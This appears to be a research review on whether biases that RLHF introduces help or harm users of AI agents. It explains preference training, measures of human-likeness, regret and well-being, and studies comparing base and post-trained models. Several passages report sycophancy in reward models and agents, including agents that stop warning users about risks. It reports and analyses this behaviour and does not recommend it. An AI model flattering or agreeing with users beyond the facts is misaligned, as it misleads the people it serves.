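# Do human-centric decision biases from RLHF improve interactions with deployed agents, and how can that be measured?

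## Preference training, agents and what the question asks

A large language model is a program that predicts text. Turning one into the kind of assistant most people use, which answers questions or carries out tasks, takes a good deal of further training. Some of that training uses people's judgements of which answer is better, and the best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Assistants trained this way often behave in ways that look considerate of people, such as being fair, agreeable, cautious and deferential. Whether RLHF caused these tendencies is a separate question from whether they benefit users, and both depend on what each stage of training rewards.

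### From base model to agent

Training begins with pretraining, in which developers adjust the model to predict the next word in a very large amount of text, mostly from the web. The result is a base model, which continues text but doesn't reliably answer questions. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model from Meta. Given an unfinished sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006, it gave the right name, then continued with other politicians' offices, fragments of a calendar and a line about plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, which had also gone through the later stages of training, stopped after giving the name and the dates of the two terms.

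Post-training is all the training that follows the base model. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which the model learns to imitate example answers to prompts. The objective is still next-word prediction, but on different text. In most recipes, preference training comes next. It works on whole answers, pushing the model towards the answer that somebody judged better and away from the one they judged worse. Many recipes then add reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, such as sums with known answers or code that must pass tests. As *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines it, a fixed rule-based checker here replaces the learned model that rates quality. Lambert roughly divides the stages by what they teach. SFT teaches the format of an answer, preference training mostly shapes style and "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify", and reinforcement learning on checkable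 tasks improves skills that can be verified.

Commercial developers publish little of this, so it is easiest to see in a fully open model. In *Olmo 3* (2025), Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues released the data, the code and a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) for every stage of a model family from the Allen Institute for AI. The version meant for chat and tool use, Olmo 3 Instruct, went through SFT on data that included tool calls, then preference training, then reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. At the preference stage, the team deliberately adjusted the data to encourage concise replies. Preference data could also make a model lean towards agreement or caution without anyone intending it.

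The training stages overlap, and their order can vary. The Olmo 3 team mixed instruction data and worked reasoning into the middle of base training, so their base model had already been trained on assistant-style text before post-training began. Their reinforcement learning covered general chat as well as maths and code, including prompts whose answers can't be cleanly checked. *Represented but misread* (2026) compares six base models with their post-trained versions. It lists the stages for one of them, Apertus 1.5 8B, as SFT, then reinforcement learning, then preference training, then a final alignment stage. A finding that post-training changed a model's choices therefore doesn't show which stage changed them.

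An agent is a language model that holds a conversation or uses tools to get something done for a user. To use a tool, the model writes a structured request, such as a search or a booking, and an outside program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads. A plain chat assistant counts as an agent by this definition, though most of what matters about agents shows only when the model acts. Lambert describes newer training recipes, which arrived with coding agents, in which separate specialist models get heavy reinforcement learning and one final model is then trained to match them all.

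RLHF usually treats an entire answer as a single action. The model gets one score for it, and the next prompt comes from a dataset regardless of what the model wrote. A deployed agent takes many steps, and each one changes the situation it faces next. Evidence about chat assistants therefore does not settle whether a habit that raters rewarded in single replies carries over to agents.

### How one comparison becomes training

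Lambert illustrates differences in style with two answers to a user who is panicking about a presentation tomorrow. One bluntly tells the user that they'll be fine and should practise the slides a few times, get some sleep and stop overthinking it. The other acknowledges that this sounds stressful, suggests one quick run-through and choosing one or two points for the audience to remember, and then tells the user to rest. Lambert doesn't say which is better. If a rater prefers the warmer answer, the prompt, the two answers and the rater's choice make up one preference comparison, the kind of data that preference training uses.

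RLHF uses such comparisons in two steps. Developers first gather many of them and train a reward model, a second model that learns to give the preferred answer the higher score. Then the assistant answers other prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and developers adjust the assistant so that high-scoring answers become more likely. They also penalize the assistant for moving too far from its starting point, because the reward model only approximates what people want and, without the penalty, the assistant will learn to exploit its errors. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose method later models followed, used 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 for the reinforcement learning.

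Direct preference optimization (DPO) drops the separate reward model. It trains the assistant directly on the pair, raising the warm answer's probability relative to the blunt one's, as measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the training. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, points out that DPO takes less compute because it generates no new answers during training. Because the method only widens the gap between the two answers, in practice both can become less likely, the rejected one more so. Lambert reports that researchers suspect the lost probability goes to behaviour that no pair in the data addressed.

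Either way, the comparison records which answer the rater preferred but not why. The warm answer in the example is also about twice as long as the blunt one and contains a piece of advice that the blunt one lacks, so a rater might have chosen it for its tone, its length or that advice. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) estimates that a comparison carries about one bit of information, however much thought went into it. It also explains that because raters reward informative answers, which tend to be long, a tired rater may simply pick the longer answer. The preferred answer may even be incorrect, since the rater only has to judge it better than the alternative shown.

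The people who compare answers for RLHF are mostly paid workers following a client's instructions, and the assistant's eventual users have no part in it. Often no person compares the answers at all. According to Lambert, nobody outside the leading companies knows how their newest models balance human judgements against those of other AI systems. For Olmo 3, the preferred answers came from a large model and the rejected ones from a much smaller model. Such pairs reflect a difference between two models and only indirectly anyone's preferences. If an assistant trained on them is deferential, the claim that it learned this from human raters is at best a guess.

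### Decision biases

A decision bias is a systematic deviation of choices from a stated standard, such as the correct answer or the expected value (the average payoff, with each outcome weighted by its probability). The decoy effect is an everyday example. Travellers are choosing between a cheap hotel across town and a more expensive one beside the station. A third hotel then opens beside the station, shabbier and more expensive than the second. Hardly anyone books it, but it makes the second hotel look like a good deal, so more travellers choose the second even though neither of the first two has changed.

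Deferring to a confident speaker is another familiar bias. When two colleagues disagree about when the last train leaves, people tend to believe the one who is guessing but sounds sure over the one who looked it up yesterday but sounds hesitant. An agent could show either bias, booking the station hotel because of the decoy or dropping a correct train time because the user confidently contradicted it.

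A bias is not necessarily a fault, because bias is measured against a chosen standard. An agent that shares money evenly is biased if the standard is its user's expected earnings, but unbiased if the standard is an equal split. People's own biases are often useful, too. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) notes that they make decisions faster but somewhat less accurate. The same paper says a model might acquire these biases from its pretraining text or from the fine-tuning that follows. For fine-tuning, Shah and colleagues list habits that plausibly influence raters' judgements, including risk aversion, a tendency to say yes, and a preference for answers that match the rater's own opinions. These habits are well documented in people, but only tests on agents can show how far each one carries over to a finished agent.

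### What "human-centric" can mean

*Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) uses "human-centered" to describe a development process in which users and other affected people take part at every stage. When applied to an agent's choice, the term can mean any of three things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

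A human-like choice matches what people actually do, including their errors. An agent makes one when it books the station hotel more often because a shabby third hotel has been added to the list. An approved choice is one that people endorse when they judge it, whether or not they would make it themselves. For example, people who would have kept all of an unexpected refund may approve of an agent that gives half of it to the user's flatmate. A user-serving choice advances the user's goals by the user's own considered judgement, as when the agent books the cheap room across town for a traveller who has said she would rather walk than pay.

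Pretraining on human text pushes a model towards human-like choice, because the model learns to continue what people wrote. Preference training pushes it towards approved choice, meaning what a rater approves on the spot. No stage trains directly for user-serving choice, though tasks with checkable answers come close when the user just wants the right answer. The usual hope is that a rater's approval tracks the user's interest closely enough. Shah and colleagues give a reason to doubt this. RLHF optimises for what the rater endorses, but people make some judgements they would not endorse on deeper reflection. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* tries to narrow that gap by estimating how rational the annotator probably was in each comparison and giving less weight to the doubtful ones. This is sensible, but it needs a standard of rationality from outside the ratings,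 and that standard is in dispute when the bias is towards fairness or kindness.

Even a perfect record of approval would reflect only the people who gave it. Ziems and colleagues object that "human preferences" is a blanket term for desires that differ and sometimes conflict. For example, the panicking speaker who wants comfort and the one who wants to hear "practise and go to bed" send the same message, so an agent that always gives the reply most raters prefer will serve one of them badly.

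### Three links

The claim that human-centric biases from RLHF improve interactions with agents is a chain, and each link is a claim of its own:

1. Preference training produces the bias.
2. The bias changes the interaction.
3. The change is good for the user.

*One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that reward models favour answers for their position and for their resemblance to particular models' writing styles. It also covers the better-known biases towards length and sycophancy, which is agreeing with, affirming or flattering a user beyond what the facts or the user's interests warrant. A simple correction worked for length and position bias but not for sycophancy. These findings are good reason to suspect preference training as a source of bias in agents. But the paper studies reward models rather than users or the agents trained with them, and an agent need not acquire all of its reward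 model's biases.

Testing whether a bias in a model's output changes what people do requires a different kind of study. *Characterizing Rhetorical Misalignment in Decision-Making with Language Models* (2026) reports that the wording of a medical evidence summary can move readers away from the best decision, even when the facts are held constant. The evidence comes from a human study based on medical licensing questions and from larger tests in which language models stood in for the decision-makers. The simulated tests deserve less weight because a model may respond to framing differently from a physician. The model that writes the summaries informs a decision but takes no action itself, and the result does not establish why it writes as it does, though preference training is one of several possible causes.

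Testing the last link requires finding out how things went for the user. Interaction quality, meaning how good an exchange is for the user, has at least three measures: the user's immediate rating, the result, and the user's later judgement. The panicking speaker may rate the warm answer highly tonight, give a poor talk tomorrow because a single run-through was too little, and decide next week that bluntness would have been kinder. The same high rating could also come before a good talk, if the reassurance let the speaker sleep.

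Evidence for one link does not establish the next. Suppose a developer shows that a travel-booking agent agrees with its users more after preference training than before. Users may ignore the change and make the same bookings. If they go along with the agent, they may do well because they already knew what they wanted and it stopped arguing, or badly because it stopped warning them about tight connections. Likewise, an experiment showing that agreeable assistants lead people into worse decisions would not show that preference training made this particular agent agreeable. Its agreeableness might come from its SFT examples or from a standing instruction to be accommodating, in which case rebuilding the preference data would not address the cause.

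## Turning "human-centric" and "interaction quality" into measures

In an example with invented figures, an agent helps people choose between two health insurance plans. The full plan's premiums are $900 a year higher, but the basic plan leaves its holder with a $5,000 bill in one year out of ten, or $500 a year on average. The full plan therefore costs $400 a year more on average. Without the agent, 70% of people choose the full plan. Whether an agent that recommends it is human-centric depends on how the term is defined, and each definition needs different data to measure.

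### Distance from people's choices

The usual measure of human-like choice is the distance between the agent's choice shares and people's. The simplest version is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two shares for each option. It is 0 when the shares are identical and 1 when the agent picks only options that nobody picks. If 30% of people pick the basic plan, an agent that always picks it is at a distance of ½ × (0.7 + 0.7) = 0.7. *SimBench* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) uses this distance in a benchmark built from 20 datasets of human answers, but it tests how well chat models predict people's shares, not what the models choose themselves.

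Describing how people choose is a different task from choosing as they do. *BehaviorBench* (2026) reports that most general-purpose models come closer to the share of people who pick each option when they estimate those shares than when researchers prompt them repeatedly and count their answers. An agent could correctly report that 70% of people buy the full plan and still recommend the basic plan every time. To measure an agent's own leanings, researchers have to sample its choices many times, with the same instructions and randomness setting that users get. *Predicting Effects, Missing Distributions* (2025) reran operations-management experiments on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model and found that the distribution of its decisions changed with the randomness setting. The model's decisions also bunched around a few values, while people's were spread out.

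Total variation distance treats an answer that is a dollar off the same as one that is a thousand dollars off. For amounts, researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which is how far, on average, they would have to move the agent's answers to match the distribution of people's answers. Measured by expected cost, the agent that always picks the basic plan is $280 away from people (0.7 × $400), which is also the average amount it saves its users. By this measure, the agent becomes less human-like as it saves its users more money.

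A distance is hard to interpret without a baseline, because even two samples of 100 people from the same 70–30 population would typically differ by about 0.05. *Designing Behavioral Profiles for Language Model Simulation of Out-of-Distribution Human Behavior* (2026) accounts for this difference in its score. A score of 100 means the simulated choices are about as close to the observed ones as another human sample would be, and 0 means they are no closer than an uninformed guess. An agent that picked the full plan 60% of the time would be 0.1 away from people, compared with 0.2 for a coin flip, and would score about 67.

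Other tests of human-likeness can mislead. *Decision Models as Scalable Economic Surrogates that Capture Human Variation* (2026) describes a Turing-style test that draws one answer from a model and one from a person, then checks which is more typical of people. A model that always gives the most common human answer can never lose this test, even though it doesn't represent people who answer differently. In the insurance example, it would put every user on the full plan. Comparisons can also mislead if the people and the model faced different choices. *Same Method, Different Task* (2026) gives distances of 0.44 to 0.50 between people and three models in an economic game, but the human data came from a different game, so the paper treats the distances only as a qualitative guide.

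Sampling an agent costs little, and published experiments often supply the human data. But the distance doesn't measure whether the choice was good or whether it suited the person the agent was helping. If people split 70–30 between two plans, an agent that assigned the plans at random in the same proportions would have a distance of 0.

### Approval and the user's own goals

To measure approved choice, researchers show people the agent's recommendation and ask whether it was the right one to make. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025) measures endorsement in two studies with 210 participants. Experts compared top-voted advice from Reddit with advice from language models, and ranked the models' advice higher overall and for effectiveness, warmth and willingness to seek advice again. The experts were judging advice meant for other people, so their effectiveness rankings are guesses about how well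 it would work.

An endorsement takes minutes to collect, but it depends on what the rater knows. Raters who approve of the basic plan when they see only the premiums may not approve when they also see the $5,000 bill. An endorsement also depends on what the rater counts as harm or benefit.

Researchers need to know a user's goals to score whether a choice serves her, so they ask about them before the session. She might say that she wants the lowest expected cost as long as no single bill exceeds $2,000. The basic plan fails that test, although it is cheaper. Some weeks later, researchers ask whether that really was her goal and score the choice again against her corrected answer. They need the second interview because people leave things out and an agent can talk a user into a goal that suits its recommendation. This measure is the most expensive, and it misses goals that people can't put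 into words and users who don't come back.

Four simple agents show how far the measures can diverge. In the table, we assume that each user, deciding alone, would have chosen the plan she first leaned toward.

| Agent | Distance from people's shares | Average extra cost per year | Users who get the plan they first leaned towards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies people's shares at random | 0 | $280 | 58% |
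| Always picks the cheaper plan | 0.7 | $0 | 30% |
| Always picks the more popular plan | 0.3 | $400 | 70% |
| Echoes the user's first leaning | 0 | $280 | 100% |

The agent that copies people's shares and the agent that echoes its user are equally human-like and equally expensive. They differ only in which plan each person gets, which a comparison of shares can't detect. Users may well rate the echoing agent best because it never contradicts them.

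### Quality on the spot, in the result and weeks later

A rating at the end of a session takes seconds and captures things that a record of the task doesn't, such as whether an explanation felt clear. But ratings can also rise for reasons unrelated to the feature being tested. *Tailored to you* (Akbulut, Breuch et al., 2026) reports a Google DeepMind trial in which 992 people discussed relationship advice with a chat assistant on five consecutive days. Some had an assistant personalised from a survey or from earlier conversations, and the rest had an unpersonalised one. Ratings of usefulness and competence rose over the week at about the same rate in every group. Without the unpersonalised group, a developer would probably have credited personalisation with the increase.

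Results are stronger evidence when someone can check them. For an agent, these are whether the answer was correct, whether it finished the task, and how much money and time the user spent, among others. Tool-using agents leave a record of much of this, which helps because ratings don't always match results. But results also depend on luck. In any one year, nine out of ten people on the basic plan are $900 better off than they would have been on the full plan, and the tenth is $4,100 worse off, however good the advice was. When the odds are known, scoring the choice by its expected cost is fairer than scoring it by the year's bills.

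Personal advice seldom has a correct answer, so researchers often measure whether people act on it. *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung et al., 2025) reports a UK AI Security Institute trial in which 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed their health, career or relationships said they had followed its advice, compared with 59.5% of a control group who had talked about hobbies. This measures influence, and people can follow bad advice as readily as good. Akbulut and colleagues tried to separate accepting good advice from accepting bad advice with a task in which the AI suggested alternative uses for a household item, some of them impossible. Personalisation didn't lead people to accept more of the impossible ones.

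Measuring again later can change a study's conclusion. Luettgau and colleagues combined ten questionnaires on mood, health and well-being into one score. Right after the conversation, people who had received personal advice scored slightly lower than people who had talked about hobbies. By the follow-up the difference had gone, so the study found no long-term harm or benefit. If it had ended with the conversation, it would have reported a small harm. The control group was also needed to interpret participants' ratings of the advice. Those who had followed the advice rated its value about one point higher on a five-point scale than those who hadn't, but the gap was just as large among people who had only discussed hobbies. Both trials tested chat assistants and relied heavily on self-report, and neither varied preference training.

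Regret relates more directly to a decision than general well-being does. Medical researchers measure it with the Decision Regret Scale, which has five statements, including that the decision was wise and that the person would make it again. *Decision regret and long-term weight evolution following laparoscopic sleeve gastrectomy* converts the answers to a score from 0 to 100 and counts anything above 25 as moderate to strong regret. The scale is quick to complete, but *Prevalence of long-term decision regret and associated risk factors*, a study of people who made intensive-care decisions for relatives and others, notes that it mainly covers the option chosen and the outcome, with little on how the person reached the decision. The study also cites research in which regret grew over time, so one measurement may come too early.

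Researchers should ask about regret for each decision separately. In *Before You Scroll Again* (2026), a study of social media use, about 80% of the variation in regret was between sessions of the same person rather than between people. Asking about the advice separately from the choice is also useful, because a user may be content with her plan and still wish she hadn't let an agent pick it. *Guidance Source Matters* (2025) does this by measuring how much people regret having used guidance from an AI or a human source.

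Well-being scales are the broadest measures. The psychologist Martin Seligman divides well-being into five parts: positive emotion, engagement, relationships, meaning and accomplishment (PERMA). Butler and Kern's questionnaire, the PERMA-Profiler, has 23 questions answered from 0 to 10, 15 of them on these five parts. *PERMA-Profiler as a multidimensional measure of well-being in a French context* (Jourdan, Serrand and colleagues, 2026) tested a French version on 612 adults. The total score was reliable, but answers to the three engagement questions agreed poorly with one another (a consistency of 0.53, where 1 would be perfect).

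PERMA's five parts may not add much to older, simpler questions about life satisfaction and mood. *Measuring well being* (Goodman, Disabato and colleagues, 2017) found a correlation of 0.98 between what PERMA measures and what those questions measure, so a shorter questionnaire might be enough. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), for instance, uses only six well-being questions to reduce the burden on its participants.

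All these scales are too coarse to judge a single decision well. *The validation of Chinese version of workplace PERMA-profiler* estimates that one person's score must change by 0.47 to 0.89 points before the change exceeds measurement error. An insurance recommendation is unlikely to shift anyone's sense of meaning by half a point. Averages over many users can reveal smaller changes, so the scales are better suited to sustained use, as with the AI coach in *GROW* (2026), whose users answered the PERMA-Profiler at the start, on day 4 and at the end of a week-long study. Even then, the results depend on what the chosen scale measures. *Optimising for Flourishing* (2026) describes an alternative whose six domains include financial security, which PERMA lacks. A loss of $400 a year would affect a PERMA score only if it changed something PERMA does measure, such as mood.

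Late measures are expensive because they require follow-up. At the rates Akbulut and colleagues report ($20 an hour, sessions of 26 minutes on average and a $4 bonus), each person who finished the intake survey and all five sessions cost about $56 in pay. Nearly 10% of those who began the sessions dropped out. *Positive Alignment* (2026) proposes avoiding the wait by measuring immediate changes in a user's sense of autonomy, competence and connection to others as predictors of later well-being. That could work, but researchers would first have to show that these changes predict later well-being for people using AI systems.

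### Whether paying for certainty is a mistake

The $400 is a loss only if expected cost is the right standard, and for some buyers it isn't. A person with few savings may manage an extra $75 a month but have no way to find $5,000 at once, so for her the full plan is worth the price. Another buyer chooses the same plan because she thinks the large bill comes one year in four. If she were right, the plan would save her $1,250 a year on average for $900. Because she has the odds wrong, her choice is a mistake by her own reasoning.

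Some people accept less to avoid regret. The economists Graham Loomes and Robert Sugden proposed a model that lowers the value of an outcome when the rejected option would have turned out better. *Regret, Uncertainty, and Bounded Rationality in Norm-Driven Decisions* (2025) applies this model to vaccination and keeps regret separate from risk aversion. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) uses a related formula for language models' risky choices. An outcome δ dollars better than the alternative is worth δ + κδ^α, and one δ dollars worse is worth −(δ + κδ^α), where κ is the weight on regret and α controls how steeply regret grows with δ.

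The full plan beats the basic one by $4,100 in one year out of ten and loses to it by $900 in the other nine. If regret has no weight, the full plan is $400 a year worse on average, as before. With α = 2, it is better once κ exceeds about 0.0004, because one very large regret outweighs nine small ones. With α = 1, it is never better, however large κ is. So a dislike of regret can justify the full plan only if large regrets hurt disproportionately. The formula doesn't determine whether an agent should cater to that dislike, since some users may want to be spared the regret and others may want to be talked out of worrying.

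The user has to settle this, and she should have the facts when she does. An agent or a researcher can show her the odds and the $400 in plain numbers and ask again. If she switches, her first choice probably rested on a mistake about the odds or the cost. If she doesn't, they can vary the price. If she has a real preference, there should be a price above which she won't buy, and it should be roughly the same whether she sees monthly or yearly figures. If her choice changes when only the wording does, it is weak evidence of any preference.

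The last step is to ask her again some weeks later, if possible before she knows whether she got the bill. *Decisional Regret in Female Oncofertility Decision Making* distinguishes regret at having decided badly from regret on learning that another choice would have turned out better. Someone on the basic plan who has just received a $5,000 bill will probably feel the second kind, even if she decided well.

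Suppose half of the people who chose the full plan switch once they see the numbers, and nobody else does. Then 35% of users want the full plan on reflection. The agent that echoes first leanings is now wrong for 35% of users, who overpay. The agent that always picks the cheaper plan is also wrong for 35%, who are exposed to a bill they would pay to avoid. The agent that picks each plan as often as people first chose it is wrong for 56%. An agent that showed all users the numbers and then followed their decisions would be wrong for none, if an informed choice is the right test of what users want.

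### Optimising for well-being and the charge of paternalism

If late outcomes matter most, developers could train for them directly. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that providers should offer at least one widely accessible, opt-in mode that they optimise and evaluate for long-term well-being. They reason that preference training rewards whatever pleases within a session, while the effects of life advice appear later. They describe a user who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Telling her once that the other person is probably just busy is reasonable. Repeating it over several weeks can delay an honest look at the situation, and comparing two single replies would never penalise that delay.

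Anderson and colleagues would keep ordinary preference training for work such as coding and summarising. For the well-being mode, they call for follow-ups days or weeks later, using the PERMA-Profiler, the Satisfaction with Life Scale and outcomes specific to the decision. Critics could object that such data are noisy and invite surveillance. Anderson and colleagues accept that measurement is hard and ask for minimal, opt-in collection. They add that the current alternative is to optimise for engagement and retention, whose long-run effects nobody audits. They also cite the trial by Luettgau and colleagues as evidence that current assistants fall short. The trial shows that advice from a popular assistant brought no lasting gain over a chat about hobbies, but not that a different training objective would have done better.

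A more basic objection is that this is paternalistic. People disagree about what a good life is, and an assistant trained to improve its users' lives has to adopt someone's view of it. Anderson and colleagues reply that users should choose the role they want: a concierge that carries out requests, a collaborator that thinks with them or a coach that challenges them. When the assistant pushes back, it should briefly explain why in terms of the user's own goals, and the user should be able to overrule it or leave the mode. They concede that this doesn't remove all paternalism, because defaults, labels and interface design still steer people.

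The reply works well for a single decision. A coach can point out the $400, learn that the user couldn't cover a $5,000 bill, and sign her up for the full plan. It works less well for training, because developers have to pick a measure of well-being before anyone uses the model. A model trained on a scale that includes financial security might push harder for the basic plan than one trained on PERMA, and a user who switches on a "well-being mode" wouldn't know which she was getting. Anderson and colleagues want providers to disclose what each mode is optimised for, which would let her refuse the mode but not change its aim. Developers would decide less on her behalf if they scored the agent against goals that each user had stated and later confirmed, but this would require far more interviews.

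## Comparing an agent's choices with people's

To find out how post-training changes an agent's choices, researchers compare a base model with its post-trained version. They give both models a decision that people have already faced and check which model comes closer to what people chose. Early studies mostly found that post-training added human biases, while the largest recent ones found that it made models less human-like overall. Almost all of this research tests post-training as a whole, on models that answer text prompts and use no tools.

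### Scoring a model against people's decisions

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next word. To find out which option a model favors, researchers give it a description of the decision that stops just before the answer, then read the probabilities of the words that name the options. Suppose a description of the two insurance plans ends with "I choose the", and a model gives "full" a probability of 0.56 and "basic" 0.14, with the rest spread over other words. Dividing each by their total of 0.70 gives 0.8 for the full plan and 0.2 for the basic one. This method avoids repeated sampling, but it needs a base version of the model for comparison. Developers of commercial assistants seldom release one, so most of the evidence comes from open models.

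One way to score the fit is the negative log-likelihood, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to a person's actual choice, with the sign reversed. The lower that probability, the larger the penalty. For the model above, the penalty is 0.22 for each person who chose the full plan and 1.61 for each who chose the basic one. If 70% of people chose the full plan, the model's average penalty is 0.64. A model that gave the full plan a probability of 0.7 would average 0.61, the lowest possible, and one that gave each plan 0.5 would average 0.69. A model that gave the full plan 0.99 would average 1.39, because it gave only 0.01 to the basic plan, which 30% of people chose.

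To compare two models across many experiments, researchers often convert the difference in penalties to Cohen's d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the scores are. If a base model averages 0.61, its descendant averages 0.65 and the standard deviation is 0.4, then d is 0.1, which is small. If both sets of penalties followed a bell curve, a random penalty from the descendant would exceed a random one from the base model about 53% of the time.

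The other common score is the correlation between the model's probabilities and people's choices, which runs from −1 to 1. A model can do well on it and badly on the first score. Suppose two of four people choose the full plan, and the model gives that plan a probability of 0.9 for the two who chose it and 0.8 for the two who didn't. The correlation is 1, because the people who chose the full plan all got the higher probability. But the average penalty is 0.86, which is worse than a coin flip's. Correlation measures how well the model's probabilities separate situations in which people choose differently, but not whether the probabilities themselves are right.

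### The early finding that tuning adds biases

*Instructed to Bias* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2024) tests three biases that psychologists have documented in people. For each bias, it uses two versions of a task, one with the feature that misleads people and one without it.

The first was the decoy effect. A model chose between a $130 phone with a quality rating of 40 and a $350 phone rated 60, sometimes with a third phone that was also rated 60 but cost $438. The second was the certainty effect, which is people's tendency to take a sure thing over a gamble that pays more on average. When people are offered $3,000 for certain or an 80% chance of $4,000, they tend to take the $3,000, although the gamble is worth $3,200 on average. When both chances are a quarter as large, they tend to choose the chance of $4,000. The third was belief bias, which is judging an argument by whether its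 conclusion is believable. "All diamonds are gems" and "some gems are transparent things" don't imply that some diamonds are transparent, but people often accept the argument because they know the conclusion is true. The error is easier to see when the same argument uses made-up words.

The bias score is the share of answers in which the model picks a target option when the misleading feature is present, minus the share when the feature is absent. A model that picks the target 90% of the time with a decoy and 70% without one scores 0.20. A positive score means the feature shifts the model's choices in the same direction as people's.

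| Model | Decoy, dearer target | Decoy, cheaper target | Certainty | Belief, valid arguments | Belief, invalid arguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 base | −0.15 | −0.17 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.04 |
| DaVinci-002 | −0.13 | −0.08 | 0.24 | 0.19 | 0.55 |
| DaVinci-003 | −0.02 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.65 |
| T5 base | 0.02 | −0.15 | 0.09 | −0.03 | 0.03 |
| Flan-T5 | −0.18 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
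| Mistral base | 0.03 | −0.05 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 0.24 | −0.03 | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.31 |

Flan-T5 and Mistral-Instruct are base models with supervised fine-tuning on instructions. DaVinci-002 is OpenAI's instruction-tuned GPT-3, and DaVinci-003 added reinforcement learning. Every tuned model scores higher than its base model on the certainty effect and belief bias, though the difference on certainty is not statistically significant for T5. The decoy results are mixed. Flan-T5 has a negative score when the more expensive product is the target, partly because it chose that product almost every time even without a decoy, which left little room for an increase.

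Itzhak and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning and RLHF each amplify biases. The evidence on instruction tuning is stronger because SFT was the only training added to Mistral-Instruct's base model, which also shows that these biases can appear without preference training. The evidence on RLHF is that DaVinci-003 had higher bias scores than DaVinci-002, most clearly for the certainty effect. OpenAI didn't publish exactly how it trained the two models, so they may differ in ways other than RLHF.

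A base model can also score low on bias because it isn't doing the task. GPT-3's base model chose the last option on the decoy lists nearly every time, whatever that option was. A model that ignores the prices can't be misled by them, but its choices aren't rational either. On the logic problems, the GPT-3 models' accuracy and bias rose together. To check whether base models just needed help with the format, Itzhak and colleagues first showed them a few unrelated examples. Most still had low scores, but the Mistral base model's certainty score rose from 0.03 to 0.31, slightly above what Mistral-Instruct scored without examples, though Mistral-Instruct's score rose with examples too. At least some of the bias that tuning seemed to add was probably there already, hidden by the base model's failure to follow the task.

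A higher bias score doesn't always mean a closer match to people. The original experiments produced no bias scores for human participants. If people scored 0.45 on certainty, DaVinci-002 (0.24) would be less biased than people and DaVinci-003 (0.67) more biased, by about the same amount.

Other early studies disagreed on whether RLHF makes models more or less like people. *Human feedback makes Large Language Models more human-like* (Contreras Kallens, Kristensen-McLachlan and Christiansen, 2024) compared the original, instruction-tuned and RLHF-trained versions of GPT-3 on language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is acceptable. The RLHF version's answers were significantly more like people's, including their errors, and it was less certain where people differed more. By contrast, *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026) cites a study by Hagendorff and colleagues in which intuitive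 biases found in earlier GPT models weakened or vanished in ChatGPT.

### A much larger test

Three biases are a narrow sample of human decision-making. In *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) assembled a far broader one, Psych-201. It contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 participants in hundreds of psychology experiments, including gambles, economic games, moral dilemmas, memory tests and logic problems. Each record is a transcript of one person's whole session. In one, the participant presses one key for real English words and another for invented ones, and wrongly classifies "seaplane" as invented. A model does well on that trial if it assigned a high probability to that mistake.

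Binz and colleagues computed the negative log-likelihood of people's responses under base and post-trained models from the Qwen3, Llama 3 and Olmo 3 families. The post-trained models fitted those responses worse than the base models did in almost every direct comparison. Averaged across experiments, d was 0.11 for instruction-tuned models, 0.14 for reasoning models (trained to work through problems step by step) and 0.07 for models also trained to handle images.

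These differences are small but convincing because they are nearly always in the same direction. Even the best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, had an average penalty of 1.557, which means it gave people's actual responses a probability of about 0.21. That figure is a geometric mean over tasks, some of which have many possible answers.

Chat models are built for prompts in a particular layout, so a layout that suits base models could have caused the gap. Binz and colleagues tried the chat layout too, and it made the instruction-tuned models' fit worse. They also considered whether post-trained models are just too certain, like the model that gave the full plan a probability of 0.99. Excess certainty alone wouldn't change how often a model gave the most common human answer, but post-trained models gave people's answers less often, so it can't be the whole explanation.

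The gap grew with newer models. For instruction-tuned Qwen models, the average d was 0.02 in Qwen2, 0.04 in Qwen2.5, 0.13 in Qwen3 and 0.16 in Qwen3.5. The base models got better at predicting people over the same period. Binz and colleagues suggest that developments in post-training are widening the gap. This is plausible, but Qwen's developers changed many things between generations, so the comparison can't show which change widened the gap.

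Binz and colleagues found that post-training reduced the fit in every area of psychology they examined, most of all in reasoning and language tasks. The drop in reasoning would be expected if training on correct answers removes human errors. They attribute the drop in language tasks to RLHF, but this is a guess. They also describe RLHF as designed to maximise user engagement, which is imprecise because the method rewards whatever raters prefer.

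One exception is Centaur, a language model trained further on people's choices in an earlier, smaller version of the dataset. It predicted people's choices better than its base model did, even on new tasks, with an average d of 0.28. So further training doesn't always make a model less human-like. The effect depends on what the training rewards, and the usual methods don't reward matching what people do.

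### Predicting people in strategic games

Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart (2026), in *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive*, propose that post-training moves models away from what people do and towards behaviour that people approve of. They compared 120 pairs of base and post-trained models from 23 families on 10,050 human decisions in games that last several rounds. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to divide a sum of money that shrinks as they delay. In the persuasion game, a seller who earns money from every sale recommends products of varying quality, and the buyer decides whether to trust the recommendation. The others were a price negotiation and two repeated games with fixed payoffs. One of these was the prisoner's dilemma, in which each player does better by betraying the other, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do.

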